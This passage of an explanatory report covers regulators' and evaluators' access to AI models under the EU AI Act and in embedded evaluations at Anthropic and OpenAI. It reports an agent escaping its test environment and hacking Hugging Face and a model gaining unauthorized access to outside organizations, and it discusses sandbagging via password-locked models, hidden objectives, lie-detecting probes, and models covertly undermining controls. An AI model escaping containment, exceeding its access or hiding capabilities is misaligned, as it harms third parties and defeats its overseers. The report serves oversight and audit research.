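Paragraph 12 of *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the datasets that the provider used to train the system, tune it (*validation*) and measure its performance (*testing*). The access must be limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. Where appropriate, it can be provided through a programming interface (API) or another remote tool, so officials could query the data without taking a copy. The Act does not require remote access, and an authority can ask for the data without first exhausting the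 documents.

The Act substantially restricts access only to source code. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Access to the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the necessity condition, and legislators added the second.

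This order reflects what software companies guard most closely, which may not be what would do the most harm if leaked. The supervisor can ask for the bank's training data much earlier than its source code, even though the data contain the incomes and debts of thousands of borrowers and the code could be mostly standard open-source tools.

### Requests and evaluations for general-purpose models

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

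The milder formal power is a request for information. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* lets officials demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Officials must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* allows this on two grounds, once the AI Office has consulted a board of member-state representatives. The first is to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Officials investigating a systemic risk don't have to request documents first, so the sequence is less strict than the one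 for a high-risk system's source code.

The Commission can run the evaluation or appoint experts to do it. Either way, it may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Providers that refuse risk a fine. The Commission says the maximum for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026, requires each decision requesting access to specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The decision can also set a minimum connection speed. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation and can include the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access the provider's own employees have.

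### Whether the law covers weights

The answer depends on who is asking.

| Provision | Who gets access | What the text names | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | National authority | Documentation and datasets | Not named |
| Article 74(13) | National authority | Source code | Not named |
| Annex VII | Certification body | Trained models, including relevant parameters | Covered |
| Article 92(3) | Commission or its experts | APIs or further technical means, including source code | Not named, but the wording is open |
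| Implementing regulation, Article 2(2) | Commission or its experts | "access to model weights" | Covered |

The Commission can therefore demand access to the weights of general-purpose models. Article 92 allows access to "the general-purpose AI model" and introduces source code with "including", which suggests that access may extend to other components. A provider could still argue that an implementing regulation cannot add to the Act it implements. Neither text specifies whether the Commission may take away a copy of the weights.

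A national authority has no express right to the weights of a high-risk system. It could try to treat them as source code, but weights result from training rather than being written by people, and the implementing regulation lists the two separately. Annex VII names parameters explicitly, so the drafters could have done the same here. That annex applies where an outside body certifies a system before sale, chiefly for some biometric systems. It does not cover a bank's credit model, which the bank certifies itself.

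An authority might do better with the EU's general market surveillance law, whose powers Article 74 preserves. This law lets officials demand access to a product's embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. They can also acquire samples and reverse-engineer them, which Article 74(5) lets them do remotely. A provider would argue that officials can't use a general power to avoid the specific conditions on source code. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, adopts that principle for the AI Office in its preamble but does not mention national authorities. A national authority thus has an arguable but weak claim to the weights and a stronger claim to run the model.

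### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, certification bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, expressly including source code. Model weights that a company keeps secret would normally qualify as a trade secret. The article also protects inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. It makes exceptions for cases such as whistleblowing and press freedom, which the EU's trade-secrets directive already exempts.

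Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary". They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The article sets no penalty for an official who breaks these duties, and the Act's general provision on penalties covers only infringements "by operators", meaning companies and others that supply or use AI. The consequences therefore come from other law. The EU's founding treaty binds Commission staff to professional secrecy even after they leave, and a company could sue the Union for damages if a leak harmed it. National officials are subject to national law, so the penalty for the same leak may differ between countries. Under EU banking law, banking supervisors may also disclose confidential information about a bank only in summary or aggregate form, apart from specified exceptions.

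Outside experts who evaluate general-purpose models must accept the same treaty duty of secrecy and maintain security protocols. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. The regulation sets no cooling-off period after an evaluation, so an expert who has just examined a model's weights could join a rival without having to notify the Commission, though the duty of secrecy would continue. The regulation is stricter about outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's file on behalf of a company facing a fine. If they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

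### Officials who follow the rules

The drafters wrote these provisions with honest officials in mind. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 167*, part of the preamble, the stated aim of the confidentiality duty is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Limits on what officials may request reduce what they learn, but once a request is justified, they can read everything it covers. The provider then relies on the officials' duties and the threat of sanctions for protection. Under a protocol that met Lindell's definition, officials would learn only the agreed result.

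Officials can also pass information on lawfully. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities must report annually to the Commission and national competition authorities anything they find that may matter for competition law. Many banking supervisors should also tell the European Central Bank about findings relevant to its oversight of banks' financial health. Since the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. Article 78 preserves duties to provide information under criminal law and allows exchanges with foreign regulators that have signed adequate confidentiality agreements.

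Many of these exchanges are sensible. For example, an equality body investigating loan refusals should probably see evidence that the banking supervisor has already collected. But each exchange leaves another authority holding a copy, and the bank has no general right to approve the exchange. Article 78 requires officials to consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it further, though its wording seems to limit this duty to certain systems used by police, border or asylum authorities.

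The same article gives public bodies a safeguard that companies do not get. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors need the right security clearance to consult it or obtain a copy.

The AI Office faces a clearer limit on reusing the information it collects when it supervises AI systems than when it supervises the models underneath them. The 2026 amendments made it the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. The Office may use information collected under these new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. This limit does not apply to national supervisors or to evaluations under Article 92.

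The implementing regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This helps keep the test data from the provider. But the provider would also use those logs to notice an evaluator copying weights or running tests outside the agreed scope. Without them, an evaluator who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary, would have less reason to comply.

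### What applies in December 2026

The powers in Articles 74, 91 and 92 have applied since August 2, 2026. Regulators have little to inspect yet for high-risk systems, because the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of their providers. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems listed by use, and from August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

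The delay also means that authorities can't yet use the source-code power, because they can demand code only to assess compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. Even after 2027, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly or it is intended for use by public authorities. A bank could therefore keep its present model outside the rules indefinitely by not changing it.

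The Commission began using its powers over general-purpose models almost immediately. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some of these providers had not joined the AI Office's voluntary discussions on copyright or published the required summaries of their training data.

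The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

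All of these were requests for information, the less intrusive of the two formal powers. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (quoted in KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

### Objections from providers

Technology trade associations objected to the source-code power while the Act was a draft, arguing that it endangered trade secrets. The extra condition in Article 74(13) addresses much of that concern. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a broader answer in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, under which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence and the public gets only a summary of the training content. A company therefore can't refuse an authority's request merely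 because the information is secret.

Companies may also exaggerate what is secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claiming a system's basic functions are proprietary can obstruct the Act's transparency duties. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the implementing regulation lets the Commission require companies to justify their confidentiality claims for each document. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before disclosure.

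Complaints about cost have changed the law more than complaints about secrecy have. The amending regulation justifies the postponement on the grounds that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a fair reason to delay duties that companies did not yet know how to meet, although borrowers have to wait longer for the protection.

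Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission officials have replied that the Act is fully in force and that they are ready to use it, but this does not settle whether it covers those incidents. A provider could ask the EU's courts to rule on the question by challenging a decision that demands access, but filing a case would not by itself suspend the demand.

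Capacity is a more practical concern. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed office has to rely more on outside experts, some of whom will probably have worked for AI companies or hope to.

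### Could a proof replace access?

None of these articles mentions cryptographic attestation, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a signed report from a secure enclave. An authority could still accept it as evidence, but a provider has no right to substitute it for access that the authority has lawfully demanded.

The best argument for attestation is the rule in Article 78 that authorities may request only strictly necessary data. If a proof reliably answers an authority's question, officials probably do not need the underlying files. The conditions on source code also support attestation, because a check that has settled the matter has not "proved insufficient". For a general-purpose model, a provider could submit a proof in reply to an Article 91 request and perhaps avoid an evaluation for compliance. The proof would not prevent an investigation of systemic risk, which can proceed even if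 the provider's answers are complete.

Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools", which could include an enclave that runs the Commission's tests on the provider's model while keeping the model hidden. The implementing regulation lets officials invite providers to propose other methods of sharing information in real time.

Other passages support direct access. Article 74(12) grants national authorities "full access" to datasets, which a proof about a dataset would not give them. The implementing regulation bars providers from imposing technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. An enclave that ran only a fixed list of tests might be such a constraint, since evaluators often need to follow up on unexpected results.

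The implementing regulation requires one form of cryptography, a qualified electronic signature on documents sent to the Commission. The signature shows who signed a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its claims about a model are true. An EU technical standard that recognized particular proofs would give attestation stronger legal standing, because a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

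### The bank under the AI Act

If the bank introduces its credit model in 2028, its regulator would be the national financial supervisor, because Article 74(6) assigns banks' high-risk systems to the authority that already oversees them. The Act sets no 5-point limit on differences in error rates. The supervisor would check whether the bank has met broader duties, such as looking for and correcting harmful bias, and could use the gap as evidence.

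The supervisor would start with the bank's documentation and logs. If the logs record each decision, the supervisor can compare those decisions with repayment histories and count errors without access to the model. This works only for applicants who got a loan, since nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

Next, the supervisor could ask for the test dataset, with the model's answers and each applicant's group. If the groups are ethnic, the supervisor's right to full access to test data seems to conflict with the 2026 amendments, which let providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other parties do not access the data. The text does not specify which rule prevails. A method that computed the gap between groups without revealing anyone's ethnicity would avoid the conflict.

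The supervisor could then test the model on new applicants through an API. By then it should have its answer, so it would struggle to show that it needed the source code. It has no express right to the weights. If the bank had built its model on another company's general-purpose model and could not supply information about that model, the supervisor could ask the AI Office. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, the Office must provide the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

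The supervisor would see the bank's documents and logs and, if it asked for them, the records of every borrower in the datasets. It could copy those records, lose them, or lawfully share findings with several other authorities. The 14 GB file would probably stay at the bank, so a leak from the supervisor would harm the borrowers more than the bank's competitive position. The bank has to trust the supervisor and every authority that receives the material, and it cannot check that they have deleted their copies. The supervisor has to trust that the logs and datasets belong to the model that decides on loans. It can check this through unannounced inspections, and a bank that supplies false information risks a fine.

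## White-box access and evaluators placed inside AI companies

The European Commission can now demand access to the weights of a general-purpose model, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator with access to the weights can run tests that no number of queries can replace, though for some questions, probably including the bank's, this access adds little. The provider's risk depends mostly on whether the weights stay on its own machines.

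### What an evaluator can do with the weights

As a model reads a loan application, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. A typical language model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. An evaluator can train a *probe*, a much smaller model, to detect something in those numbers. The simplest kind calculates a probability

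p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are values that the probe learns from labeled examples, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe can tell an applicant's ethnic group from the activations although the application never mentions it. The information is then available inside the model, perhaps because the applicant's address gives it away, but the model may make no use of it. The evaluator can check by shifting the activations in the direction w while the model runs and seeing whether the loan decision changes. A recording of the activations isn't enough for that test.

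Weights also let an evaluator compute *gradients*, which show how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives all of them, whereas an evaluator limited to queries would have to vary the inputs one at a time. Gradients speed up the search for failures, such as a trivial rewording that turns a refusal into an approval.

*Fine-tuning*, or training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. A credit model is unlikely to have hidden abilities of this kind, but a chatbot that refuses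 to help with hacking may still be capable of it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, but an evaluator who does so never sees the weights and has to trust the provider to apply the training faithfully.

Finally, the evaluator can check whether the model it is testing is the one the bank uses. It can compare a digital fingerprint of the weight file with a fingerprint of the file on the servers used for loan decisions. It can also rerun a sample of past applications and compare the results with the bank's logs, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. Both checks require access to the bank's live systems or records as well as the weights. Without that access, the bank could show the evaluator a fair model and use another one.

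### How much access an audit needs

In 2024, when outside evaluators often had little more than black-box access, Casper and colleagues argued that such access was insufficient for rigorous audits. They pointed out that attacks using gradients find failures more efficiently than trial and error, that a model's internals help explain why it failed, and that fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that other tests miss. They drew on a wide range of earlier research but did not measure how much each additional level of access would improve a particular audit.

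In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how these three resources affect an audit. Their experiments use a probe to represent the auditor. They vary the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it gets, and its number of parameters, which represents the auditor's computing power. They train a probe for every combination and keep the best score. They then draw level curves, which connect combinations with the same score. If one curve joins a combination of deep access and few queries to one of shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade access for data. If a curve runs parallel to an axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the score. The scores are lower bounds, because a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

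Their first task is similar to the bank's. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the probe estimate how far apart each one's average predictions were for two groups. The bank's regulator wants the gap in error rates, which also requires knowing who repaid. The probes saw between 4 and 100 queries at a time. Among the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, access to the internals made little difference, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can be estimated from those outputs alone.

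The bank's regulator can therefore deal with an uncertain result by testing more applicants. With 1,000 from each group, it estimated a gap of 4 points but couldn't rule out one above 5. If the error rates stayed at 9% and 13%, about 5,300 from each group would be enough for 95% confidence, because the margin of error would then be

1.645 × √((0.09 × 0.91 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 5,300) ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point. No access to the weights would be necessary.

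The second task is to detect a provider that cheats. When asked about an applicant it would reject, the bank might secretly run its model on a similar applicant it would approve, and report that answer. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 classifiers. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

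Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about the applicant that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model and could not make up for limited access.

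Even with every layer, those average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69. An evaluator who can run the weights doesn't need a probe for this, since rerunning the query would expose the swap. The probes in the experiment used internals reported by the provider. A provider might forge those too, although Goyal and colleagues think forging many consistent layers is harder than changing one answer.

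In the third task, the probes tried to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from a public dataset in which some instructions told the model to deceive the user. On average, the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Data could make up for some of the missing access, but not all of it:

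| Transcripts | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Mistral was the only model for which enough data could make up for missing layers. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

The lie detectors performed much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More data sometimes made this worse, plausibly because the probe learned quirks of its training examples. A regulator that obtained white-box access to run such a detector could place too much confidence in wrong results.

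These results support Casper and colleagues on manipulation and lies, where access to internals made a large difference. The results on the fairness gap count against their view, but the experiment did not test for the biased reasoning that Casper and colleagues think such statistics can miss. It also gave no probe access to the weights or training data, only to activations at most. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and the team with only an interface did not. The result is striking, but it comes from very few teams and can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

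Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could use such curves to negotiate, with a company offering more queries if it won't allow access to the model's internals. The curves show how much each resource helps the audit, but not how much proprietary information it exposes. For example, the extra 8,600 answers that the regulator needs from the bank could also be used to train an imitation of the model.

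### What each kind of access gives away

A regulator that takes the 14 GB file away has the whole product, and the bank has no sure way to get it back. The regulator can also fine-tune the copy and attack it without leaving any trace in the bank's logs.

An evaluator who works on the bank's machines can take away only what the bank allows and what they remember. Nobody can memorize the model's 7 billion weights, but an experienced engineer can easily remember how many layers it has, which data improved it most, and which expensive experiment failed. For a frontier developer, such knowledge may be worth almost as much as the weights, because a rival can use it in its next model.

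What leaves the room can still be large. Suppose the evaluator records activations for 2,000 applications of 500 tokens each. At two bytes per number, a single layer with 4,096 numbers per token comes to

2,000 × 500 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 GB

which is more than half the size of the model. In their lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. The same treatment would reduce the bank's 8.2 GB to about 1 MB, and the detectors in the experiment worked well on data in that form. A provider could do the compression on its own machines and release only the result. Testing inside a secure enclave takes the idea further by keeping the evaluator's staff away from the internals altogether.

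Grey-box access can leak parts of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. This also revealed the width of the models' layers, which OpenAI had kept secret. They estimated that recovering the final layer of a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on the detailed word probabilities that the interface returned. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to restrict how users could adjust and read those probabilities.

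The final layer is a small part of a model. If the bank's model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its final layer holds about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), or 2% of the total. The attack would be nearly useless against a credit model that returns a single probability for each applicant, because it needs many scores per query. But the attack shows that a provider can misjudge what an output reveals. Goyal and colleagues list other research in which people used ordinary interfaces to extract training data from models or to train rival models on the original models' answers.

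### Six evaluators at Anthropic

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The access included raw *chains of thought*, the working text that a model writes before its answer. Companies guard that text because a rival could train its own model on it. The four companies also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

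After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies, when negotiating the terms, sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that companies' most valued secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

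Six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, under terms Anthropic describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They work on company hardware in company offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

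METR's published work shows how much a company's use of such rights can vary. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on much deeper access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

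Most of the difference is probably because the earlier reviewers had seen only a risk report and so had less confidential information to reveal. Anthropic said it made the later redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Redactions made for a narrow purpose can thus still remove most of the evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

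### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is checking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's internal tests of model behavior. Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' internals, is helping monitor and debug training.

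The four roles differ in independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and comments that this looks much like contract work. METR, by contrast, can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, query the relevant versions of the model, and read its monitoring records.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

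| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
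| What the company can hold back | Confidential information, through redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affect its conclusions | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

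Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will study at least one internal-only model, but it may publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released, which is the tightest publishing restriction in the table. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

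Apollo's staff cannot publish what they learn in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from having employees' mistaken offhand remarks published, but it also gives the company some control over whether accurate but awkward ones are published.

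OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles the company published in September include time to fix problems before assessors make them public. Security researchers usually give software makers time for the same reason, which makes sense when criminals could exploit the weakness. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's safety tests are poor, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

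### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. Their daily work is fairly similar. Both sit among employees, read internal documents and watch staff make decisions, and both learn things that competitors would pay to know.

A bank cannot choose its examiners, refuse them entry or end their stay, and its supervisor can order it to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, too few staff, and too little independence. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure of connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them.

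Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The terms removed the veto, but evaluators still depend on the company, which can decline to renew the arrangement if it dislikes a report. The draft SAFE AI Act would change that by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so customers rarely learn what they found. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but it can tell the public, customers and legislators what it concluded, and a company that wants their trust has to respond.

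Banking also shows that access does not guarantee effective oversight. The OCC had experienced resident examiners with legal powers at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees were opening accounts that customers had not requested. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and had not properly followed them up.

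### Access is not yet evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The access given to the six METR employees produces nothing until they run tests and others can judge the results.

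A company that invites outside investigators in can still limit what they examine and publish, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside inquiry consisted of three METR researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

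Critics think the November agreements repeat some of these faults. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". Only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage the people with the most to report.

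In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the program, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say clearly that it falls short of what Altman promised. Both points seem right. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, so it should soon be clear whether the pilots were a first step.

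There is also a good case that embedded evaluators can find things that evaluators with other kinds of access can't. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally for months before release. Others depend on whether the company monitors those models and how its staff respond when something goes wrong. An evaluator can't learn this by querying the final product. METR's November assessment, an early example, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to letting AI build its successors.

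Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to confirm or refute, so that access produces evidence. Its work at OpenAI tests four such claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their controls and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. When evaluators refute a claim this specific, the result is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion. But the company helps choose the claims, so a serious problem may fall outside all of them.

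Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for how much an audit proves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception. In January 2026, they regarded the first level as the best of current practice, the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and the top two as not yet feasible. Even the Anthropic arrangement probably falls short of the top two, because METR sees the company's systems largely through tools that the company controls.

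### When the evaluator's own systems fail

Evaluators attract thieves for the same reason regulators do. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

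METR also restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a code name. This would reduce the damage from a single stolen password. It offers less protection against an involved researcher who later joins a rival, which is why OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

In addition to the risk of theft, an evaluator's own environment can fail, as the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported in 2026. An evaluator that tests a model's hacking skills has to contain a model that may be good at escaping, and OpenAI failed to do this before the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator with a smaller security team than OpenAI's is unlikely to do better on its own equipment.

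Both risks are reasons to keep the work on the provider's machines, but the provider can then see the tests and could train its next model to pass them. An evaluator working on a company laptop should assume that the company can read its contents, and may want to keep some test questions elsewhere until just before using them.

### An evaluator in the bank's office

To answer the 5-point question, an evaluator could spend a few days at the bank with a list of 10,600 test applicants whose repayment history it knows. It would compare the fingerprint of the model it was testing with that of the model on the loan servers, run the applicants through the model, and count the errors. The bank would check the report before releasing two error rates and the fingerprint. White-box access would become useful if the gap between the error rates were too large, because the evaluator could then use activations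 and gradients to look for the cause.

The evaluator would see the model at work and probably learn its architecture, along with whatever employees mentioned informally. It could pass that knowledge to another bank or unintentionally use it there. It could not take the weights unless the bank's controls failed. The bank has to trust a few named people and its own security, which is far easier than trusting every system the regulator will use.

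The regulator has to trust more. If it sends its own examiners, it relies on their skill and on the bank's machines to report fingerprints and answers correctly. If it relies on an evaluator invited by the bank, it also depends on that evaluator's willingness to displease the bank.

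## Fairness certification in which the regulator never sees the model

An evaluator who works in the bank's office will leave with some knowledge of the model, which no contract can erase. The bank would be safer if the regulator learned only whether the model passed. Segal and colleagues designed a certification scheme with this aim. It assumes that the provider may cheat in any way and that the regulator is honest but curious.

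### An imaginary go-between

Secure computation lets a bank and a regulator test the bank's model for fairness by exchanging messages that reveal only the agreed result. The protocol replaces a third person whom both sides would have to trust. The bank would give this person its model, and the regulator would provide a list of test applicants with each one's group and repayment record. The person would run the model on every applicant, count the errors in each group, announce whether the gap between groups was small enough, and forget everything else.

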